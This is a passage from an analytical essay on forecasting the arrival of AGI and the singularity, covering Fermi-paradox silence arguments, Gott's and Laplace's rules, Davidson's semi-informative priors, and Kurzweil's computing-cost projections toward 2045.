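| Moderate (late 20th century) | 25 years | 0.03 | About 500 years | 5 |
| Rapid (early AI era) | 5 years | 0.14 | About 100 years | 1 |
| Driven by superintelligence | Under 1 year | 1 or more | Under 20 years | Under 0.2 |

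The factor of a million is a guess, but an error in it matters far less than an error in the doubling time. Raising the factor to 10^15, a billion times as large, makes the window only two and a half times as long.

The galaxy would have one detectable civilisation if civilisations lasted only 100 years, as in Garrett's 2024 proposal, or if they were detectable for only 100 years, as in the later model. The others would be dead in the first case, but may have flourished for millions of years in the second. We can't distinguish these cases by counting signals, although they imply very different things about what AI does to the species that builds it.

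### Where the growth rates came from

Garrett took the exponential from Kurzweil. The two slower doubling times come from the inventor Buckminster Fuller, who estimated that human knowledge doubled about every 100 years until 1900 and about every 25 years by 1950. For the five-year figure, Garrett pointed to AI models, which he took to double in capability in about a year or less, and to Moore's law, under which computing power doubles about every two years. He chose five years as a slower rate for technology as a whole, writing that it "seems reasonable for our purposes". He also wrote that AGI might arrive before the end of the decade.

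The model therefore applies a timeline for AI without testing it. Someone who believes that superintelligence will make technology double every year can use the formula to calculate the length of the detection window, but the formula gives no reason to accept that belief. Nor has anyone measured *K*, which would have to combine rockets, medicine and radio on one scale.

Garrett lists several reasons why the window might be longer. One is that individual technologies usually follow an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off. He replies that a civilisation's overall technology is the sum of many overlapping S-curves and can keep growing exponentially, which is true as long as new curves keep starting. Physical limits, such as waste heat from rising energy use, would eventually slow growth. A society might also stop on purpose, or keep old transmitters running because replacing them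 costs too much.

Garrett's most damaging caveat concerns beacons, transmitters built to run unattended for millennia. If one new civilisation arose each century and one in a hundred left a beacon that lasted a million years, the galaxy would contain about 100 working beacons but only one civilisation in its 100-year window. Garrett considers his central result robust despite such exceptions. It may be robust for a typical civilisation, but a few unusual ones could produce nearly all the detectable signals.

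He also notes that searches are more likely to find civilisations that advance slowly. If slow and rapid growers were equally common, but detectable for 2,000 and 100 years respectively, about 95% of the detectable ones would be slow. Even a successful search would therefore give a forecaster a poor sample for estimating the usual pace of technology.

Earth's radio history supports the idea that a civilization is easy to detect for only a short time, but not the idea that AI ends that period. Between about 1930 and 1990, a small number of powerful transmitters dominated our signal. Billions of weaker digital devices have since replaced them as the main source, and most searches are not designed to find such signals. Humans made this change without superintelligence, so another species could also go quiet long before it built thinking machines.

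### What the silence favours

Bayes' rule determines how much the silence should change our beliefs. Consider the hypothesis that machine intelligence usually arrives early, say within two centuries of radio, and the alternative that it usually arrives late or never. The odds between them after observing the silence equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probability of silence under the first hypothesis to its probability under the second. Silence is evidence for early arrival only if it is more likely when machines come early than when they come late or never.

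At least four explanations predict silence:

| Explanation | Why we detect nothing | What it implies about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Life or intelligence is rare | Nobody is close enough | Nothing |
| Civilisations are short-lived | Few exist at the same time | Early machines, but only if AI is what ends them |
| Machines become undetectable | We do not recognise their signals | Early machines and rapid progress |
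| Machine intelligence comes late or never | Biological species stay near home and leak only weak signals | Late machines, or none |

There are other explanations for the silence. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) accepts only two, that technological civilisations have been rare or that they are deliberately hiding from us. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* suggests that technology runs into limits everywhere, which fits the last row of the table. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) build a model in which we should expect no contact if Earth's evolutionary timeline is typical.

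The silence of the sky is weak evidence about when machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that early and late arrival are equally likely, and that in either case there is a 50% chance that life is too rare for us to hear anyone. If life is common, suppose the chance of silence is 90% with early arrival and 60% with late arrival. The overall chance of silence is then 95% with early arrival and 80% with late arrival, so hearing nothing raises the probability of early arrival from 50% to 54%. If the chance that life is too rare is 90% instead, the probability rises only to about 51%.

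The 90% case deserves to be taken seriously. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) cites an argument by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord that the biological terms in the Drake equation are so uncertain that we could plausibly be alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe. The 60% is also probably too low, because people have searched so few stars. The update shrinks towards zero as that figure approaches 90%.

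### Machines that should be easier to see than their makers

The update reverses if thinking machines are more visible than the species that built them. With the 90% and the 60% swapped, silence lowers the probability of early machines from 50% to 46%.

Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objected to Garrett's first proposal on the grounds that machines that outlived their makers could explore other star systems, and we should be able to see their activity. Garrett wrote that a postbiological civilisation would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. He took the absence of such civilisations as further evidence that something stops technological species within a few centuries. But a superintelligence that kills its makers still exists afterwards, so this explanation also needs a disaster that removes the machines, such as a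 nuclear war that destroys both them and their makers.

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson gave this puzzle its usual form. He listed nine steps from a suitable star system, through single cells, sex and tool-using animals, to an "explosion" of colonists across the universe. Since we see no sign that anyone has completed the ninth step, at least one of the nine must be extremely improbable. He called the combined obstacle the Great Filter. Our prospects may be good if most of the filter lies in steps our ancestors already took, but they are bleak if it lies ahead. Hanson already included machine intelligences among the possible colonists, so AI can be the filter only if both the people and their machines fail to spread.

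Machines that spread through space look hard to stop because spreading could take so little energy. Ivliev estimates that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would carry about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space receives in roughly nine hours. At that speed, the probe could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) modelled self-copying machines that spread between galaxies at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, the machines would have filled half the universe by now if just one galaxy in a million had ever launched them.

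Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that advanced civilisations would avoid building self-copying probes because such probes are dangerous. The astronomer Sergey Popov argues that rational AI would see little point in conquering a galaxy. Ivliev disagrees, and expects machines to spread quietly, with small probes that we could easily miss. Each of these replies may describe what most machines would do, but it explains the silence only if nearly all of them do it. If a thousand civilisations each had an independent 1% chance of producing machines that expand conspicuously, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 23,000. Quiet expansion best explains the silence, although Ivliev still concludes that old civilisations with such machines probably never arose within reach of us. Hanson thinks that most of the filter lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, the steps we understand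 least.

*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion to Garrett's from the same silence. Dougan argues that machines will never become conscious and will remain tools that stop working once their makers die out, because otherwise we would see them colonising the galaxy. But if life is rare, that would explain their absence equally well, without any claim about machines.

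The visibility argument, like Shostak's conclusion about aliens, barely depends on how long a civilization takes to get from radio to thinking machines. If that took 20,000 years instead of 200, the machines would reach us later by about 0.2% of a ten-million-year journey across the galaxy.

### Our own history as a biased sample

The physicist Brandon Carter's 1983 hard-steps model supports the view that intelligent life is rare. It also shows why our own past is a poor guide to the usual pace.

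Carter noticed that humans appeared about five billion years into the Sun's ten-billion-year life. The time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence depends on biology, and the Sun's lifetime depends on physics, so there is no obvious reason for the two to be similar. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) illustrates this by noting that only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives are within a factor of ten of Earth's one-year orbit. If evolution usually needed much less than ten billion years, we should have appeared on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that it usually needs much more. On most planets, the star would then die before intelligence evolved, and the rare intelligent species would have to appear before their star died, often late in its life.

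Hanson explains the consequence with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the locks would take 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. He will almost always fail, but in the rare cases where he opens all five, the third takes about 12 minutes on average, and the fourth and fifth about 14 minutes each, although the fifth is ten times as hard as the fourth. Someone who saw only the successful burglaries could not tell from the times how hard the last two locks were. Humans looking back at their own evolution are in the same position.

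Mills and colleagues challenge the hard-steps model's premise that the timing of evolution is unrelated to the timing of changes in the planet. Humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, which Earth's atmosphere reached reliably only about 400 million years ago. People therefore could not have lived here for the first 91% of the planet's history, even if they were easy to evolve. Evolutionary steps that seem to have happened only once may also have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out or the first success crowding out later ones. They do not claim to have refuted the model, but they offer a testable alternative with no hard steps. If they are right, rare life is a weaker explanation of the sky's silence, and other explanations have to account for more of it.

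The silence is a biased observation too. If machines had taken over our region before humans evolved, nobody like us would be here to notice, so we were bound to find our planet uncolonised. Kipping points out that one standard way of reasoning about observers makes our existence compatible with a universe that is 99.9% full of machines. Distant galaxies may not provide better evidence. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) argues that expanding civilisations, if they exist, must spread very fast, so light from the regions they control would reach us only shortly before they did.

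The history of technology has a milder version of this bias. Evolution had to produce us before the Sun made Earth uninhabitable, but no such deadline forced engineers to get from radio to computers in 45 years. However, people ask when AI will surpass them only once they have computers or can imagine them. A species that asks this within 130 years of inventing radio has probably moved quickly, and slower species are missing from the sample. We have not yet built machine intelligence that surpasses us, so our progress so far does not guarantee that the next step will be quick. If superintelligence usually destroys or replaces its makers, most species that ask about the date ask before it arrives, whether it is ten years away or ten thousand.

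## Predicting from the years already spent on AI

Forecasters can also use the timeline of AI research itself, which requires no assumptions about aliens. A summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field in 1956, with the aim of making machines simulate every feature of intelligence. Seventy years later, by most definitions, nobody has built a machine that matches people in every area of intelligence. Some forecasters have used little more than those two facts to estimate how much longer it will take.

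### Gott's Copernican rule

Astronomers since Copernicus have done well by assuming that Earth has no special place in the universe. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) applied the same idea to time. He argued that anything we observe has few special moments and many ordinary ones, so we are probably observing it at an ordinary one.

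If you come across something at a random moment in its life, *t* years into a total of *T*, the fraction *t*/*T* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. There is therefore a 50% chance that it lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The future is three times as long as the past when the fraction is 1/4, and a third as long when it is 3/4, so there is a 50% chance that the thing lasts between *t*/3 and 3*t* more years. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, which puts the fraction between 1/40 and 39/40 and the remaining time between *t*/39 and 39*t* years.

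Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. His rule gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2 years 8 months and 24 years more, and it fell 20 years later. In *Space Longevity*, he reported a test on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. The 95% intervals had held for 94.55% of them, with one case undecided. This is less impressive than it sounds because the intervals are so wide. For a leader four years into office, the interval runs from five more weeks to 156 more years.

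Applied to AI, the rule predicts the end of the period in which people work on machine intelligence without achieving it. That period had lasted 70 years by 2026. The 50% interval is another 23 to 210 years, which means 2049 to 2236, and the 95% interval is about 2 to 2,700 years. The median is another 70 years, or 2096. (The wait could also end because people give up, which the rule does not distinguish from success.)

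The physicist Carlton Caves, in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), accepted that the rule contains a grain of truth but denied that it has the universal predictive power Gott claimed. Counterexamples are easy to find. The rule would give a woman of 90 a 50% chance of reaching 180, but we know that people don't live that long. We know less about how long it takes to build a thinking machine, but we know something. In 1957, after one year of AI research, the rule would have given a 50% chance of success by 1958.

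### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed beforehand that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is then

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

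This is the share of successes you would get if you had seen one extra success and one extra failure before you started counting.

For AI, let each year of research be a trial, and count every year so far as a failure. After 70 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/72, and the chance of another failure is 71/72. The chance of 19 more failures, which would take us to the end of 2045, is

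71/72 × 72/73 × … × 89/90 = 71/90

The chance of success by 2045 is therefore 19/90, or about 21%. Gott's rule gives almost the same result, 19/89, because Laplace's formula approaches Gott's as you divide the years into shorter and shorter trials.

Both calculations count from 1956, but other starting years are reasonable. Davidson (2021) considered 1650, 1945 and 2000 as alternatives in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. One could also argue for 1843, when Ada Lovelace published her notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine, or for 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the present boom.

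| Start | Reason for starting there | Failed years by 2026 | Chance of success by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Philosophers try to represent thought with symbols | 376 | 5% |
| 1843 | Lovelace's notes | 183 | 9% |
| 1945 | Electronic computers | 81 | 19% |
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 21% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's becomes affordable | 26 | 41% |
| 2012 | Neural networks take over image recognition | 14 | 56% |

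The choice of starting year matters because Laplace's rule ignores failures before that year and gives equal weight to all failures after it. Someone who thinks only large neural networks ever had a chance of success will count from 2012 and get 56%. The estimate falls to 9% or less for someone who counts from 1843 or earlier, perhaps because they think the difficulty lies in understanding thought, whatever the machinery. The calculation can't settle who is right, because they disagree about how AI works.

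### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule is that its initial probabilities are too high. Before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, or 99% in the first ten if each trial is a month instead of a year. Nobody should have been that confident in 1956, and a forecast that starts far too high will still be too high after 70 failures.

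In his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and hears each year how much time, labour and computing power has gone into AI, and that AGI does not yet exist. He then asked what she should believe in 2021.

He kept Laplace's trials but lowered the chance of success in the first one. If that chance is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance for the next trial is 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance of success within the next *m* trials is

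*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. (Davidson also varied how quickly failures lower the chance, which made little difference within the range he found reasonable.) He chose *N* by looking at four reference classes:

| Reference class | Davidson's reasoning | Chance in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out failures | 1 in 300 if cautious, 1 in 50 if optimistic |
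| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | If there were ten, fewer than 0.5 would probably arrive in a decade | Below 1 in 100 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | History contains perhaps two | Below 1 in 130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians resolve an open one at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year | About 1 in 170 |

He considered the first class the most informative and mathematics the least, and described all four arguments as fairly weak. His preferred figure for the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. That figure implies a 25% chance of success within a century of work. After 64 years without success, from 1956 to 2020, it implies a 16/379 chance, or about 4%, of success in the 16 years to 2036.

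This largely removes the dependence on the start date. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2045 is 3.8% if we count from 1843, 4.9% from 1956 and 5.7% from 2012. Laplace's rule gave 9% to 56% across the same start dates. Someone who expected a project to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure, so it hardly matters how many decades she counts. But the estimate now depends on the choice of *N*. Counting from 1956, a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 gives 1.7% by 2045, and 1 in 100 gives 10%.

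A calendar year counts as one trial whether ten people are working on AI or a hundred thousand. Davidson therefore tried a second definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work that researchers have put into AI. He estimated from published papers that this total was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 past years count as 159, the 16 future years count as 40, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises to 40/498, or 8%.

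In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest system. This version gave a probability of 15%, partly because Davidson expected spending on computation to rise and the price of computation to fall, and partly because he put half the weight on a recent start date.

| A trial is | Low estimate for AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
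| A 1% increase in total research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson combined the three versions, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and reduced the weight of any version that made AGI by 2020 very likely. Overall, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He stressed that other people using the same method would get different results.

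### What the reviewers questioned

Davidson's reviewers suggested other reference classes that could change the forecast a lot. One was the delay between the first idea for a technology and a working version. Their examples were computers, which took about a century (Babbage to Turing), and flight, which took more than two thousand years (the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers). Davidson did not work out what this class implies, but if the median delay for such projects matched the computer's, AGI would have about a 10% chance of arriving by 2045, and less than 1% if it matched the aeroplane's. The reviewers also proposed ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, most of which nobody has achieved at a reasonable cost.

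Another objection is that research is not a series of independent attempts with the same chance of success. AGI will presumably need many steps, each building on earlier ones, so it had almost no chance of arriving in 1957. Davidson discussed this in his reply to two of the reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. He tested models in which several steps must succeed in sequence, and found that after about 50 years of effort their yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of his simpler model's. This supports the formula only if we don't know how many steps remain.

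A reviewer was also uncomfortable with expressing this ignorance as a single probability. We would give heads a 50% chance both for a coin we know is fair and for a coin whose bias we know nothing about, but we should trust the first figure much more. Davidson's wide range partly shows how little evidence supports his 8%. *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) begins by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them throughout, so that readers have to search for them. The search is worthwhile with this method, because the choice of *N* affects the answer more than anything else.

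A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, rejected the whole approach, calling the prior "useless" because there is no clear-cut first trial and so no sensible probability for it. This seems too harsh. Davidson's figures do not depend on 1956 having been a real attempt, and people can discuss "a 25% chance within a century" without mentioning trials. But the commenter is right that the forecast depends mostly on a number nobody has observed.

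### Whether we are asking at a random moment

Gott's rule assumes that we ask at a random moment during the wait. But far more people ask when AGI will arrive now than did in 1960. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, if the number of such people grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of them live within the last doubling time before then. A randomly chosen one should therefore give AGI an even chance of arriving within one doubling time.

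We can estimate this by using the number of AI papers as a rough proxy for the number of interested people. According to Davidson, the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by 11.4% a year over two decades, or doubled every 6.4 years. With that growth rate, the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving moves from 2096 to about 2033, and the chance of AGI by 2045 rises from 21% to 87%.

I would not trust the earlier date any more than the later one.

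The forecast depends only on the doubling time, so with the same growth rate a researcher in 1980, 1990 or 2000 would also have expected AGI within about six years. It also assumes that interest keeps growing until AGI arrives. Still, the comparison shows how much Gott's rule depends on how the random moment is chosen, because picking a random person instead of a random year moves the median by more than 60 years without any new evidence about machines.

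### How a near miss counts as a failure

All these rules record only whether the goal has been reached, so they ignore progress towards it. Computer chess is an example. Counting from 1950, when the mathematician Claude Shannon published a paper on how to program a computer to play, 45 years had passed by the end of 1995 without a machine winning a match against the world champion. Laplace's rule therefore gave a chance of 1/47 for the next year. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov but lost the match. Under the rule, 1996 was another failed year, so the chance for 1997 fell to 1/48, but Deep Blue won the rematch that May.

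Forecasters who measured progress did much better. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line to predict, correctly, that a machine would overtake Kasparov in 1997. But the paper also says that no comparable measure existed for progress towards high-level machine intelligence. Without one, forecasters could reasonably fall back on elapsed time.

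Davidson's method can account for a little information about progress if we treat AGI as a set of separate breakthroughs. Under Laplace's rule, a breakthrough still outstanding in 2020 had a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. If two independent breakthroughs were outstanding, the chance that both would arrive by then was 4%, and for three it was 0.8%. However, the chance for three is the same whether they are all that AGI ever required or the last of a thousand, because solving the other 997 does not raise the model's estimate for those that remain.

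The same problem affects the forecast for AGI today. In Davidson's calendar-year version, the chance of AGI arriving in the following year falls from 1 in 364 at the end of 2020 to 1 in 370 at the end of 2026, assuming it doesn't arrive this year. Over those six years, AI went from writing passable paragraphs to reaching gold-medal-level scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Counting trials by computation makes the problem worse, because each larger training run that falls short of AGI adds more failures.

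Whether AGI has already arrived is now open to dispute. OpenAI's president welcomed people to the AGI era in September, and for anyone who agrees with him, there is no waiting time left to predict. Davidson admitted that his method might give much the same answer for a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI. That mattered less in 2021, when no system was close to meeting any of these definitions.

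### Using the rules as a starting point

Davidson's reply to most of these objections is that he meant his 8% as a starting probability, which evidence about actual AI systems should raise or lower, and not as a final forecast. In 2021 he thought this evidence would lower the chances for the next few years, since the best systems were far from AGI. He calculated that if it ruled out AGI before the end of 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%, mostly because fewer years would be left.

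The results of 2025 and 2026 now point the other way. The strength of evidence needed to raise the chance of AGI by 2045 to 50% depends on the starting probability. Davidson's preferred first-year chance gives a starting probability of 4.9%, or odds of about 1 to 19, so the evidence would have to be about 19 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2045 as if it does not. Starting from Laplace's 21%, it would have to be only about four times as likely.

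How strong the evidence is depends on judgement. Suppose, for illustration, that machines would be as capable as they are today in half of the histories where AGI arrives by 2045, but in only one in twenty of the others. The evidence would then be ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2045 than if it doesn't, which would raise Davidson's 4.9% to 34% and Laplace's 21% to 73%. Someone who puts more weight on the models' unreliability and their weakness at physical work would use a smaller factor. The result still depends on the starting probability, but it depends at least as much on the judgement about current systems, which can't be derived from the number of years spent on AI.

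The rules are more useful for showing that a long record of failure doesn't mean AGI must be far off. If the chance of success was 1 in 300 in the first year, 70 years of failure reduce it only to 1 in 370. A forecaster who thinks AGI has almost no chance of arriving in the next decade therefore needs another reason, such as a belief that it was always likely to take many centuries, or evidence that today's methods cannot produce it.

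## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the date 2045

For most of AI's history, forecasters had no direct measure of progress towards human-level AI, but they could easily look up how fast computers ran and what they cost. Ray Kurzweil built the best-known forecast on those figures. Pointing to the same curve for both dates, he expects human-level AI by 2029 and the technological singularity to follow around 2045.

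### Good, Vinge and Moravec

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but his argument is about what happens once the first one exists and doesn't establish when that will be.

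In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the previous few decades. AI was only one of the routes he considered, along with computer networks that "wake up", people working very closely with computers, and biologically improved brains. He expected many false starts in software, so he thought machines that think would probably arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

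Vinge cited Hans Moravec's estimate that computer hardware was 10 to 40 years from matching the brain. Most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines agreed, which meant parity between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more than people assume, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the first minority should have expected parity in about 2007 and the second in about 2042.

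### The law and the model behind it

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, each stage produces more capable methods that help create the next stage, so progress speeds up exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into improving it, so the rate of exponential growth itself increases. Any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually runs out of potential. Engineers then switch to another method, a change Kurzweil calls a paradigm shift, and the growth continues.

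He also gave a simple model for computing. Let *W* stand for knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that the computing power a dollar buys is proportional to *W*. Suppose too that new knowledge accumulates in proportion to the computing power in use. Then

d*W*/d*t* = *k* × *W*

and *W* grows exponentially at the rate *k*. If spending on computation, *N*, is growing as well, the rate becomes *k* × *N*, which rises every year. When *N* grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate is itself growing exponentially. (The final formula that Kurzweil printed for this case simplifies to an exponential of *t*², which grows more slowly, but his assumptions do lead to a double exponential.)

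The model assumes no diminishing returns, and its conclusion depends on that assumption. If discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates, so that *W* increases at a rate proportional to its square root, then *W* eventually grows only as the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last. Kurzweil's own figures provide some evidence of diminishing returns. He expected spending on computation to rise tenfold between 2005 and 2030, or nearly 10% a year. In his model, the growth rate of computing power should then also rise by nearly 10% a year. In the curve he fitted to the twentieth century, it rises by only about 1.2% a year, so unless spending used to grow very slowly, something was slowing progress.

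### Two kinds of evidence

Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers, starting with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census. For each, he calculated how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. By his account, this figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Five successive technologies produced the trend: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last of these, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

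He fitted this curve to the data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's curve for the computing power that $1,000 buys gives 0.00001 calculations per second for 1900 and about 2.5 billion for 2000. He estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in every connection. The curve reaches that level in about 2023 and the level of ten billion brains in 2049, which matches the dates he published in 2001.

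Kurzweil's other evidence is the shrinking interval between historical milestones. Early advances such as sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By AD 1000 a major shift took a century or two, and by 2001, he wrote, it took only a few years. He concluded that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, which gives 20,460. The discrepancy hardly matters, because nobody has defined a "year of progress" well enough to check either number.

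The computing data are much better, since speeds and prices are recorded. But they measure how much computing a dollar buys. A forecast of machine intelligence also needs an estimate of how much computing would match the human brain, and a reason to think that a machine with that much computing would be as intelligent as a person.

### How the calculation reaches 2045

*The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil's 2005 book, supplies a threshold. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation, which runs roughly as follows:

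1. One human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform 10^26.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second, or ten brains' worth.
3. By then the world will spend $10^12 a year on computation, which is a billion lots of $1,000. It will therefore add at least 10^26 calculations per second each year, as much as all living human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second. The same yearly spending will then add 10^35, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
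5. An expansion on that scale will be a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability, which is the Singularity.

The date depends heavily on the threshold chosen in the fifth step. Kurzweil thought the early 2030s were too early, because adding one humanity's worth of computation a year would not yet expand our intelligence enough. AI Impacts found it unclear why that amount would be too little when a billion times as much would be enough. A threshold of one humanity's worth a year gives a date in the early 2030s. If growth between steps 3 and 4 is steady, a threshold a thousand times higher gives about 2036, and one a million times higher gives about 2041. The computing data give no reason to prefer any one of these thresholds.

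A smaller gap is that the calculation counts only the hardware made in a year, although the total in use would be a better comparison with all human brains. This makes little difference. If production doubles every year and nothing wears out, the total is about twice the latest year's output, which moves the date about one year earlier.

The required pace is a bigger problem. Between steps 2 and 4, the computing power that $1,000 buys rises by a factor of a billion in about 13 years, which is 30 doublings of just over five months each. Kurzweil gave a range for step 3 that went up to 10^29, and starting from the top of that range leaves 20 doublings of about eight months each, close to what his 2001 curve implies for the 2040s. Even so, a 2045 date requires computing to improve much faster than it ever has.

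### Why 2045 is not the date for human-level AI

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is 2029. He first predicted in 1999 that a computer would pass the Turing test by then. In this test, judges hold text conversations with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. He has a bet on the prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that he describes as much harder than other versions of the test. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him making the broader claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". A machine could hold a convincing conversation without being able to cook dinner, so whether people judge him right in 2029 may depend on which version they use.

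Kurzweil's date of 2029 depends on both the hardware curve and a judgement about how long the software research will take. On the 2001 figures, a supercomputer would match one brain by 2010, and $1,000 of computing would do so in about 2023. That leaves 6 to 19 years before 2029 for people to write the software, which Kurzweil expected them to do mainly by studying the brain.

On Kurzweil's timetable, machines would match human intelligence by 2029, 16 years before the singularity in 2045. The later date is when he expects computation to reach a particular amount, and the word "singularity" adds a claim about the effects. In 2001 Kurzweil called it "a rupture in the fabric of human history", though he said that growth rates would stay finite and that the break would look abrupt only from our present point of view. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence itself.

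Predicting the rupture from growth in computation requires knowing how much extra computation increases intelligence. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* treats the theory as a claim about how fast machine intelligence will grow, but Kurzweil's curve shows only how fast computing gets cheaper. If each doubling of computation adds a fixed amount of ability, a billionfold increase would add about 30 of those amounts. That might or might not change the world, but calling it "a billion times the intelligence" would be misleading.

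### Errors in the brain estimate and in the growth rate

Kurzweil argued in 2001 that even if his estimate of the brain's computing capacity were wrong by orders of magnitude, his dates would move by only a few years. The date-shift formula, *D* × log₂(*F*), shows when this is true, where *D* is the doubling time and *F* is the factor by which the estimate is wrong. The table gives the shift for three errors and three doubling times: 8 months, which his 2001 curve reaches in the mid-2040s; 16 months, his more recent figure; and 1.7 years, a recent measurement for AI chips.

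| True requirement compared with the estimate | Doublings | Shift if *D* is 8 months | If *D* is 16 months | If *D* is 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times lower | −6.6 | 4 years earlier | 9 years earlier | 11 years earlier |
| 1,000 times higher | 10 | 7 years later | 13 years later | 17 years later |
| 1,000,000 times higher | 20 | 13 years later | 27 years later | 34 years later |

He was right about the 8-month column, at least for moderate errors. On slower curves, a thousandfold error costs well over a decade.

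Kurzweil has since lowered his estimate of the brain's computing capacity from 10^16 calculations per second to 10^14. If nothing else had changed, this should have made his 2045 date four to nine years earlier, but he kept the date the same. Slower growth than he expected would push the date later and could justify keeping it, but the two corrections would cancel exactly only by luck.

### What a dollar of computing buys now

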